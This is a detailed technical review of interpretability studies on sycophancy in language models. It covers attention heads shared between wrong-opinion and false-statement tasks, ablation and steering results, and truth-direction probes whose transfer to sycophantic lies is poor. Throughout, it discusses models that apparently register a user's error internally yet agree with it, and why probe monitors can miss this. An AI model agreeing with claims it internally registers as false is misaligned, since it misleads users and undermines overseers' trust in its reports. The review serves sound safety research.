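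Another control compared sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. Of the 100 features in Llama-3.1-8B that responded most to wrong opinions, 41 were also among the 100 that responded most to false statements, and 24 were among the 100 that responded most to the sentiment of film reviews. Pandey therefore describes the shared mechanism as evaluating statements in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

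### From shared heads to a shared circuit

Pandey sets four criteria for including a head in a shared circuit:

1. It ranks among the top K on both tasks, with different trivia questions in each.
2. What it writes for the two tasks points in a similar direction, more so than chance would explain.
3. Patching confirms its causal effect.
4. It is relevant to the model's behaviour.

The first criterion alone seems to have selected the heads, because the sets that Pandey disables in later experiments are the same size as the raw overlaps. Some heads might have failed the second criterion. Among the 20 most important heads in each of six models, the average cosine between the two tasks was between 0.43 and 0.81, but individual heads in Qwen3-8B had cosines as low as −0.27. Pandey assesses the fourth criterion separately, because disabling the heads has little clear effect in the largest models.

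Two tasks can share heads that send their output to different places, so Pandey tested whether the tasks also share connections. The test used path patching, which applies activation patching to one connection between components at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on the sycophancy task correlated at 0.993 with their effects on the true-or-false task. Correlations among all three tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.988 to 0.995 in Phi-4, which a different company developed. In Llama-3.3-70B, tracing connections between heads required too much computation, so Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output.

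These correlations are good evidence that the tasks use the same routes through the network, but they do not show what information those routes carry. Both main tasks require a verdict, "yes" or "no" in one and "true" or "false" in the other, and a false claim normally requires the rejecting word. Heads that turn a finished verdict into approving or rejecting words would therefore rank high on both tasks and have similar connections. Consistent with this possibility, when Pandey applied the output matrix to the shared direction in Gemma, one end favoured words such as "neither" and "none", and the other favoured "yep", "agreed" and "yes".

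The wrong answers, which someone has to add because TriviaQA supplies none with its questions, may also have been implausible in some consistent way. If so, heads that respond to odd combinations of question and answer would rank high in both tasks.

### Disabling the shared heads

Pandey next set the output of all 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model then endorsed 81% of wrong opinions, up from 28%, while its accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference rather than knowledge.

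Since disabling any heads with large weights might disrupt a model, Pandey repeated the experiment with random heads whose output matrices had the same norm. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the output margin by 3.91, and zeroing the matched heads shifted it by 0.61. The shifts were 4.60 and 0.17 in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.45 and 0.31 in Mistral-7B. The size of the heads' weights therefore does not explain the effect in most of the six models tested.

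The unchanged accuracy is some evidence against the claim that these heads carry a signal of falsehood in both tasks. If they did, and the model relied on that signal, zeroing them should have lowered accuracy on the true-or-false task too. Other components may be able to compensate for their loss in that task, or the heads may matter mainly for choosing between "yes" and "no" in reply to "Am I correct?"

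Accuracy also barely changed in Qwen2.5-32B, falling from 68.5% to 67.5%. Pandey cites a third model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy stayed at 50%. That result is not evidence of preserved knowledge, because half of the statements in this task are true and a model that always answered "true" would score 50% with or without the heads.

Qwen3-8B's results also count against the idea that the heads help a model resist pressure. The model endorsed every wrong opinion before any intervention, and zeroing the shared heads lowered its agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages left agreement at 100%. Averaging removes the differences between prompts and keeps the constant part of the outputs, so the 61-point drop must come from losing that part, and it provides little evidence about a signal that distinguishes false claims from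 true ones.

#### Agreement with everything

The jump in Gemma-2-2B from 28% to 81% covers only wrong opinions. A model that had simply become more likely to say yes would show the same jump, and it would also accept more correct opinions. A more extreme case comes from Gemma-2-27B, where Pandey removed a direction instead of heads:

new activation = h − (h · d) d

The sycophancy direction d is the average difference between activations for wrong and correct opinions, scaled to length 1. Removing d raised the share of wrong opinions the model endorsed from 10.5% to 100%. If d mostly represents a leaning towards "no", removing it leaves the model with its default answer, which may well be "yes".

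Asking "Am I wrong?" would help distinguish between the explanations. If the ablation removes a signal that the claim is false, the model should treat the user as right and answer "no". If it removes a push towards the word "no", the model should answer "yes" more often.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with false claims, such as a user saying that 18 − 12 is 5, and agreement with true ones, such as a user saying that it is 6. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (cosine about 0.99) and almost unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). This is evidence against a single representation of agreement throughout the network. The middle layers evidently distinguish the false claims from the true ones. However, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so the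 agreeing replies used to find these directions were probably scripted.

The steering results are less conclusive. Adding the direction for agreement with false claims made the model accept more false claims and left its agreement with true claims unchanged, but it already accepted every true claim, so that agreement could not rise. In the reverse test, the researchers suppressed agreement with true claims, but agreement with false claims was already near zero and could not fall. Pushing a single yes-or-no direction up and then down would produce both results.

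### Sufficient but not necessary

Pandey tested the heads for sufficiency by restoring their clean activations in a corrupted run, and for necessity by replacing their outputs with averages. In the largest models, the heads passed the sufficiency test but failed the necessity test. Positive values in the table are effects in the predicted direction.

| Model | Restoring shared heads | Restoring random heads | Averaging shared heads | Averaging random heads |
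|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +19.4% | +1.0% | +12.9% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +13.1% | +0.7% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +13.2% | −3.4% | −20.1% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the failures at 70 billion parameters to redundancy. The 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B are about 1.1% of the total, and other heads could perform the same function when these are removed. Llama-3.3-70B also agreed with only 3.5% of wrong opinions before any heads were removed, which limits what a change in the rate can show. Redundancy is plausible, but it would predict values near zero, and −20.1% is well below the random heads' −3.4%. Pandey reports a p-value of 1.0 for the −20.1% result, which suggests a one-sided test that would miss an effect in the unexpected direction.

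Pandey relies more on the result of removing the sycophancy direction. Removing it raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Removal tests necessity, although Pandey groups this result with the evidence for sufficiency. The result also does not show that the shared heads are the source, because any component can write to the direction.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found a similar gap between the effects of adding and removing directions in a Gemma-2 model. They prompted the model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and extracted directions for each style. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered between 40% and 98% of the change in behaviour, depending on the style. Removing such directions from an agreeing run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain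 and colleagues also attribute the difference to redundancy, so the gap is not unique to Pandey's method.

One of Pandey's tests of sufficiency is weaker than it looks. Pandey disabled every attention head in a model and then restored the shared heads one by one. In Phi-4, restoring a single head raised agreement with wrong opinions to 41%. But the complete Phi-4 agrees with only 1% of them, so the restored head does not reproduce the model's behaviour. A model with one working head can also hardly process the question, so its "yes" is more likely an arbitrary bias than deference to the user.

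### What happens when the model does agree

The claim that a model registers an error and then overrides it applies to cases where the model agrees with a wrong opinion. Pandey, however, averages write-norms over all wrong opinions, including those the model rejected. Models such as Phi-4, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.3-70B rejected about 90% or more of them, so their averages mostly describe cases where the model resisted. A head that responded to falsehood only when the model went on to say "no" could still rank near the top.

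Qwen3-8B therefore provides the best support for Pandey's conclusion. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the causal tests, yet 25 of its top 34 heads for wrong opinions were also top heads for false statements. A difference in the word the model chose cannot explain the heads' response. The heads might still have been reducing the margin by which "yes" won, but a smaller margin for false claims would itself be a sign that the model had registered the error.

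Pandey compared trials where the model agreed with trials where it resisted in a separate logit-lens analysis, the one that showed no late override in Llama-3.1-70B. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 and fell to 3.5. Pandey interprets the peaks as detection followed by override in small models. But the gap can widen because the resisting trials move strongly towards "no" in the middle layers, so it doesn't show that the agreeing trials ever favoured "no", which an override of a formed answer would require.

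### Shared heads before and after training

If training removed the sycophancy but left the heads in place, that would suggest that training changes how the model uses the signal. Comparing Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B can test this, because the two models share pretrained weights and differ only in post-training.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
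| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Increase after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Pandey concludes that the new post-training reduced agreement but only masked the circuit. The counts show that each version has many shared heads, but not whether the two versions have the same ones. The larger increase in Llama-3.3-70B also does not mean that the old behaviour was still present, because adding that increase to the starting rate gives about 30% agreement, well below the roughly 50% that Llama-3.1-70B reaches after the same intervention.

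Pandey also trained two models against sycophancy using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The 1,000 training examples rewarded disagreement with wrong opinions and agreement with correct ones, so that the models would not learn simply to disagree. As a control, Pandey randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies, which kept the amount of training the same but left no consistent preference to learn.

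The real training reduced agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on users' wrong opinions detected plain false statements about as well as before. Its AUROC fell by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The sham training changed the AUROC by at most 0.002.

A model that learns to reject wrong opinions and accept correct ones has to tell them apart, so the training gave it no reason to discard a signal of falsehood. The probe score would therefore be expected to stay stable whether or not the original sycophancy involved an override. The sham control would have been more useful if the score had changed, because it could then have shown whether training of any kind was responsible. The experiment measured the probe's performance rather than the overlap between heads, so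 it does not directly show that the shared heads survived.

There is better evidence that some of these heads predate post-training. Pandey found that 7 of the top 15 heads were already shared in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Chen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B head by head. Seven of the ten early heads that contributed most to agreement were the same in both, but the tuned model's top ten had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model. The late heads that retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both. In this model, post-training seems to have increased the influence of a stated opinion without changing how the model looks up answers.

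### Heads for the opinion, heads for the answer

Chen and colleagues argue that the heads Pandey identified probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. Pandey compared prompts containing wrong opinions with prompts containing correct ones. Because every prompt contained an opinion, a head that only transmits the opinion would not be expected to stand out. Chen and colleagues instead compared prompts with and without an opinion, and identified a group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that act before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer.

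Probes on these heads' outputs could identify the answer the user had proposed, but identified the correct answer poorly. On questions where the user's opinion had always changed the model's answer, replacing the outputs of four heads with those from a run without an opinion cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Disabling any one of the ten heads lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6%. These heads therefore make the model more likely to agree, whereas Pandey's shared heads in Gemma-2-2B make it less likely. The two findings are compatible if some heads transmit the opinion and others respond when it is false.

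The opinion heads apparently transmit a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself, so their output has nothing to refer to outside the original prompt. When Chen and colleagues copied that output into an unrelated question, the original question's wrong answer became only slightly more likely. The increase was about a fifth as large as when they copied the output of the late retrieval heads.

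Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval step in more detail in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, using persuasive passages instead of a user's opinion. In a Llama-3 model, one head in layer 17 copies whichever option it attends to. Replacing only its attention pattern with the one from a run without persuasion raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average, close to the 47 points from replacing its whole output. Earlier heads respond to keywords in the passage and redirect this head's attention, a process that does not require the model to judge the passage false.

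Pandey's heads work differently. In Gemma-2-2B, the top shared heads attended to much the same positions, mainly punctuation and words from the template, whether the user was right or wrong, but they picked up different information there. Earlier components must therefore compute the verdict, if it is one, and these heads transmit it from those positions.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that under strong pressure the correct answer does not survive at all. They trained probes to read the correct letter on medical exam questions without a hint, then applied them to runs with a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician". On questions where Gemma-2-9B followed the physician, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. The researchers call this erasure and consider it confirmed because a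 nonlinear probe also failed.

The probes' 5% accuracy is far below chance, so they may have detected the answer the model was about to give, as in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment. A nonlinear probe trained on the same runs has the same weakness. Training new probes on the hinted runs would show whether the model still encodes the correct letter in another form. Even if it doesn't, it could represent the physician's claim as false.

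## Whether one truth direction covers agreement with false claims

A linear probe can be trained to detect falsehood in plain statements such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". If a model represents a user's false claim in the same way, the probe should also give high scores when the model agrees with that claim. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that such probes performed barely above chance when a 70-billion-parameter model gave in to users. Pandey tested the opposite direction on smaller models and found that probes trained on users' wrong opinions detected plain false statements fairly well.

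Poor transfer of a truth direction doesn't settle whether a model registers a user's error, because the model could register the error but represent it differently from an ordinary false statement. These results may therefore be compatible, even though they appear to conflict.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types:

| Type | Example of a true statement |
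|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Each type has about 1,200 statements, except for the ethical set, which has 4,000. Every statement outside the ethical set appears as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact", so the activations come from a claim the model itself seems to be making.

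For the sycophancy set, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B science, mathematics and medicine questions from MMLU and recorded its answers. They then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who states an answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. The researchers paired each switch with a control that uses the same question and biography, but in which the user prefers the answer the model originally gave. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish them by detecting agreement.

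In a third set, called expectation-inverted, true and false statements come after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A false statement then complies with the instruction, and a true one counts as the lie.

The probes were logistic regressions on residual stream activations at layer 33 of 80, averaged over the reply's tokens. Ying and colleagues chose that layer because probes there transferred best among the five truth types, but it may not be the best layer for sycophancy.

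### Good transfer between facts, poor transfer to sycophancy

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | The same set | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |

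A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every set, about as well as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model contains truth directions of different generality, and that training on a single set fails to find the general ones.

The probes may fail on the sycophancy set more because of the form of the reply than because of the user's opinion. In most of the plain sets, the reply states a fact in words. In the sycophancy set, the reply is "I believe the best answer is (D)", where only the letter distinguishes right from wrong. A useful control would test the same probes on wrong letters that the model gives when no user has offered an opinion.

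The labels are reversed in the expectation-inverted set, so a perfect detector of literal falsehood would score 0 on it, and a perfect detector of departures from what the prompt asks would score 1. A score of 0.55 matches neither kind of detector.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can end up below chance without the truth having disappeared from the activations. In this experiment the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on allies might have learned either. With rivals they are opposites, which means that for any such probe

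AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, the probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. The activations still contained the truth, since a probe fitted on allies and rivals together had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read only a copy of the true value retained from the prompt.

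The probe that scores 0.28 on plain statements ranks true statements above false ones 72% of the time (1 − 0.28 = 0.72). We would expect this if the probe had partly learned to detect literal truth, which its training data labels as the "lie".

The probe trained on all the data has to give high scores to false statements in ordinary prompts and to true statements after the instruction to be dishonest. No weighted sum of literal truth and prompt type can do that, just as no weighted sum of two digits can detect whether they match. The activations must therefore contain something besides these two features. "Truth" is a loose name for it, and "not what this prompt calls for" is a label that fits both cases.

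### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. The ordinary cosine between two lists of weights was near zero for most pairs of sets, including pairs with excellent transfer. They replaced it with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If every dimension varied equally and independently, this would reduce to the ordinary cosine.

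In real activations, most dimensions hardly vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 effective dimensions, out of 8,192, account for the variation in their data. A probe's weights on the other dimensions barely affect its scores but can dominate its ordinary cosine with another probe. For example, if two dimensions have variances of 100 and 0.01, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 100) / 101, or −0.98, so they appear to be opposites. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1) / 101, or +0.98, because both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension.

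Across pairs of training and test sets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine predicts transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

The fit is close because the Mahalanobis cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a set's own probe ranks its examples almost perfectly, any other probe will rank them well to the extent that its scores correlate with that probe's. The measure therefore describes failed transfer well but does not identify its cause. It also requires a probe trained on the target set, and anyone with the labels to train one could measure the transfer directly.

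### General directions that detect but do not steer

Ying and colleagues then separated the general directions from the specific ones. They fitted a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this several times. The first general direction classified every set with at least 85% accuracy. After removing 21 directions shared by all or some of the sets, they fitted probes to one set at a time. Most of these probes still classified their own set well but were close to chance on the others. A probe trained on one set can therefore pick up a mixture of general and specific directions, and its failure on other sets doesn't show that the general ones are missing.

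The general direction was poor at steering, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers measured the effect on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type:

effect = change in [log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)]

Directions specific to one set had an average effect of +0.05 and the general direction had an effect of −0.07, which multiply the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.05 and 0.93. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered those odds more than the general one did. But no user states an opinion in these questions, so the experiment can't show whether any of the directions would help a model resist a user's opinion.

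Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, useful for detection but not used by the model itself. Other work also finds that the best method for detecting a behaviour is not always the best for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared logistic regression with the difference of means in Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and the difference of means was better at steering it, while the reverse was true for sycophancy.

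### Pandey's better transfer

Pandey trained a logistic regression on 100 prompts in which the user's opinion was wrong and 100 in which it was right, then tested it on plain true and false statements about different trivia. The AUROC was 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.84 in Mistral-7B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A probe trained directly on the plain statements in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.88, so scores of 0.83 to 0.85 may be close to the best possible.

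The experiment differs from that of Ying and colleagues in nearly every respect:

| | Ying and colleagues | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Main direction of transfer | Plain statements to sycophancy | Sycophancy to plain statements |
| What the sycophancy label marks | The model gave up its own answer | The user is wrong |
| Model's reply in the sycophancy set | Always agrees | Agrees or disagrees |
| Where the probe reads | Tokens of the reply | Last token before the reply |
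| Depth in the network | 41% | 85% |
| Form of the answer | Option letter | Words |

Several of these differences favour Pandey's probe. In both of its tasks, the model reads a question and an answer written out in words and gives a verdict. If the model usually rejects wrong opinions, the probe might also succeed by predicting the rejecting word, which is "no" in one task and "false" in the other. That explanation fits Qwen3-8B poorly, because the model endorsed every wrong opinion in Pandey's other tests and did no better than guessing on plain statements. Qwen3-8B did not report the errors in either task, but the probe still transferred at 0.85, which is the study's best evidence that one signal covers both.

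Transfer also varies by layer. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.83 at layer 22 but only 0.67 at layer 14. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between facts and sycophancy peaked twice in most models, in the middle layers and again in the late ones.

The low score for Qwen2.5-1.5B could simply reflect a small model and few labels. Pandey used 200 labels for every model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained truth probes on seven base models of the same family. Even with a million labels, the AUROC was 0.82 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.94 for the 72-billion-parameter model. The probe needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on the smaller model, and 240 on the larger one.

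#### Pandey's reconciliation

Pandey suggests another explanation for the difference: probes trained on the full residual stream overfit to details of one task, which leaves their weights nearly orthogonal (cosine about 0.1). In this explanation, directions computed as a difference of means capture only what the tasks share, and transfer succeeds at 0.83 in that shared subspace.

Pandey's description of the method contradicts this, because the probe that scored 0.83 was a logistic regression on the full residual stream, the kind of probe that should have failed. The cosine of 0.1 is also weak evidence, since Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosines between probes that transferred at 0.99. Pandey also credits identical templates for both tasks, but the wording is identical only within each task. One task asks "Am I correct?" and the other asks whether a statement is true or false.

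The differences in the table are more likely explanations. Changing them one at a time in the same model would show which matter.

### One set of heads, several directions

Pandey finds that many of the same attention heads respond to wrong opinions and to false statements, but a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Pandey ranks a head by how much its output changes, regardless of direction. If a head adds an extra (5, 0) to the residual stream for a false statement and (0, 5) for another contrast, it scores 5 on both, but the two changes are at right angles. A probe that had learned only the first direction would not detect the second change.

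Pandey found a similar pattern after adding contested claims that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In all five models tested, more heads than expected by chance ranked near the top for all three categories: wrong opinions, false statements and contested claims. The overlaps were 51 to 1,755 times the chance level, though the lowest, in Gemma-2-2B, was only four heads. The direction for contested claims was nearly orthogonal to the direction for factual errors, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. The directions for wrong opinions and false statements had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 in the late layers of six models. Shuffling the labels still produced cosines as high as 0.30 to 0.50, depending on the model, so part of that similarity is not specific to the labels.

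Pandey takes the orthogonal direction as evidence that the heads do not write one all-purpose truth signal. It is only weak evidence against the possibility that they merely push towards "no". Such a push should also appear for contested claims, but Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B agreed with at least 93% of these, so their replies hardly varied and the push had little chance to show up. Setting the shared heads to zero had small effects in opposite directions, making Gemma-2-2B lean more towards agreement and lowering Llama-3.3-70B's agreement rate by 6.5 percentage points.

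### Before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues report that post-training moves a model's representation of sycophancy away from its representations of other kinds of falsehood. They trained probes on all the plain sets except the ethical one, then tested them on sycophancy in Llama models before and after post-training. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B base models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. They suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

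The researchers fitted new probes for each model, so the drop could come from the fitting as well as from the model. Jayabahu demonstrated this problem with 14 versions of a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights never changed. When the model spoke to rivals, probes refitted for each version had AUROCs between 0.08 and 1.00, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.00. Ying and colleagues found an effect of post-training in Qwen models only when they fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, which also suggests that the fitting matters.

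The link to behaviour is uncertain too. Llama-3.3-70B shows the separation but gave in to the user only 8.5% of the time.

Pandey emphasises that extra training against sycophancy barely changed how well the probe transferred. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr, a further-trained version of it, but the rank correlation between the two tasks' heads stayed at about 0.85.

These findings are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues. The training against sycophancy started from chat models, so any separation caused by the original post-training would already have been present. The head rankings also don't measure direction, so they could stay the same while the heads wrote the two signals in increasingly different directions. Testing Pandey's probe on the base and chat versions of one model would allow a direct comparison.

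### Giving in on facts and on opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares cases where the model gives in on facts with cases where it gives in on opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant first corrects a false claim, and in the opinion conversations it first declines to take the user's side. The user then pushes back. The researchers trained probes at the end of the assistant's next reply to detect whether the model had given in.

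| Model | Probe trained on | AUROC on facts | AUROC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Both | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in much the same way, while Llama represents them more distinctly. The cosine between the two steering directions was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The Llama results also match the pattern Ying and colleagues found, in which probes transfer poorly between two sets but a probe trained on both does well on each.

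A signal of falsehood can't explain the transfer in Gemma, because the opinions are neither true nor false. The probes there may have learned something closer to giving in to the user, or the typical wording of a reply that gives in. The study also can't show whether the models registered the user's error. The user is wrong in every factual conversation, so a signal of that error would be the same whether or not the model gave in.

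Steering worked slightly better when sycophancy on facts and sycophancy on opinions had separate directions. In Llama, one combined direction lowered sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions at best, while two directions with separately chosen strengths lowered it to 9% and 7%. Some improvement is expected just from having a second strength to adjust.

### Agreement, praise and a possible truth direction

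Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement from praise, such as telling the user "You are brilliant". The praise direction was nearly orthogonal to the directions for agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B, with cosines below 0.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the praise direction changed the rate of praise by an average of 39 percentage points across layers, and the rate of the more affected kind of agreement by about 8. Separate directions are not surprising, since praise and agreement use different words, but a probe for "sycophancy" in general could detect flattery and miss agreement with a false claim.

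The cosine between agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones falls from 0.99 to 0.07, which is more relevant to whether there is a shared truth direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret this fall as two distinct representations, but one direction for agreement and another for truth could also produce it.

Let A be the change in the activations when the model agrees, and T the change when the user's claim is true. Suppose A and T are at right angles, their effects simply add up, and the data contain agreement and disagreement with true and false claims in equal numbers. Comparing each kind of agreement with all the other examples then gives, up to a scale factor,

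direction for agreeing with false claims = A − T

direction for agreeing with true claims = A + T

cosine = (|A|² − |T|²) / (|A|² + |T|²)

The cosine is 0.99 when T is 7% as long as A, and it falls to 0.07 when T grows to 93% of A's length. The split would then mean the model begins to represent whether the claim is true in the middle layers, while its representation of agreement stays the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Comparing their directions with a direction derived from plain true and false statements would test this account.

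### What a failed transfer shows about recognition

A detector trained only on plain false statements would rank the sycophantic lies of Llama-3.3-70B little better than chance, which is a serious problem for monitoring. This failure to transfer also counts against the idea that the model represents every falsehood in one prominent way at the layer and tokens tested.

Ying and colleagues' probe trained on the sycophancy set scored above 0.95 on new examples from that set, although the model agreed with the user in all of them. The model's activations differed between agreement that contradicted its own earlier answer and agreement that matched it. The pattern of transfer was much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that agreeing with the user meant endorsing a false answer. The transfer results therefore do not show that the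 model failed to recognise the user's error. This evidence fits the definition of registering an error without reporting it, and the model is much larger than most in this literature.

If a sycophancy dataset uses scripted replies and its labels match whether a statement is false, probes could transfer perfectly between it and plain statements without showing anything about a model that agrees with false claims of its own accord. Wu and Wei built their sycophancy set from true and false statements by having a user state each one and a scripted assistant agree. The label records whether the statement is false, so the "sycophancy" probe is a truth probe in a different setting. In the data that Bajwa and Poesio used, the scripted reply is false in every sycophantic example and true in every other one.

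Ying and colleagues avoided this by using the model's own answers, but their high score has other possible explanations. If the same question appeared with several biographies, some in the training data and others in the test data, the probe could have memorised which letter was wrong. It might also have detected low confidence. Llama gave in more often when its confidence in its original answer was lower, and the sycophantic reply in each pair contains a letter to which the model had assigned a lower probability. Detecting this may not require a probe, because the low confidence could also be visible in the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

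## How much of the hidden verdict is already in the output probabilities

Signals other than low confidence might also be visible without a probe. A probe may decode information that exists only in the activations, or information that is also in the output probabilities and is lost only when the model picks a word.

In the most detailed test, on logic problems, most of the internal signal was still present in the output scores, but a constant bias towards one word kept it from showing in the answer. But the share that reaches the output varies a lot between tasks, and this test did not include a user who argues for a false answer.

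### The case for hidden knowledge

Many papers claim that language models contain information that their output doesn't show. Orgad and colleagues made one of the best-known cases for this by probing the model's activations at the words that contain the answer. They compared these probes with scores based only on the model's output, such as the lowest token score within the answer and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

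| Model | Task | Probe at the answer | Best output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Pronouns and gender bias | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Pronouns and gender bias | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | Mathematics | 0.95 | 0.89 |

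The probes lost most of this advantage on tasks they had not seen in training. Across ten datasets, a probe trained on one rarely beat the output scores on another, except when both required a similar skill, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of error rather than a universal one.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave hidden knowledge a formal definition. For each question they collected many candidate answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one:

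K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher average K than any score based on its output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidates were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ordered three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), P(True) ordered five (K = 0.625), and a linear probe ordered all eight (K = 1).

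Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 questions covering the same four kinds of fact, but they did not train the three output scores. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but a score fitted to the same training questions might have narrowed the gap.

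In an earlier study, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined why probes and outputs disagree in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In "confabulation", the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe did well on different questions. They used "deception", without implying intent, only for cases where both were confident and only the probe was right. These deception cases were rare on two of the three datasets. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

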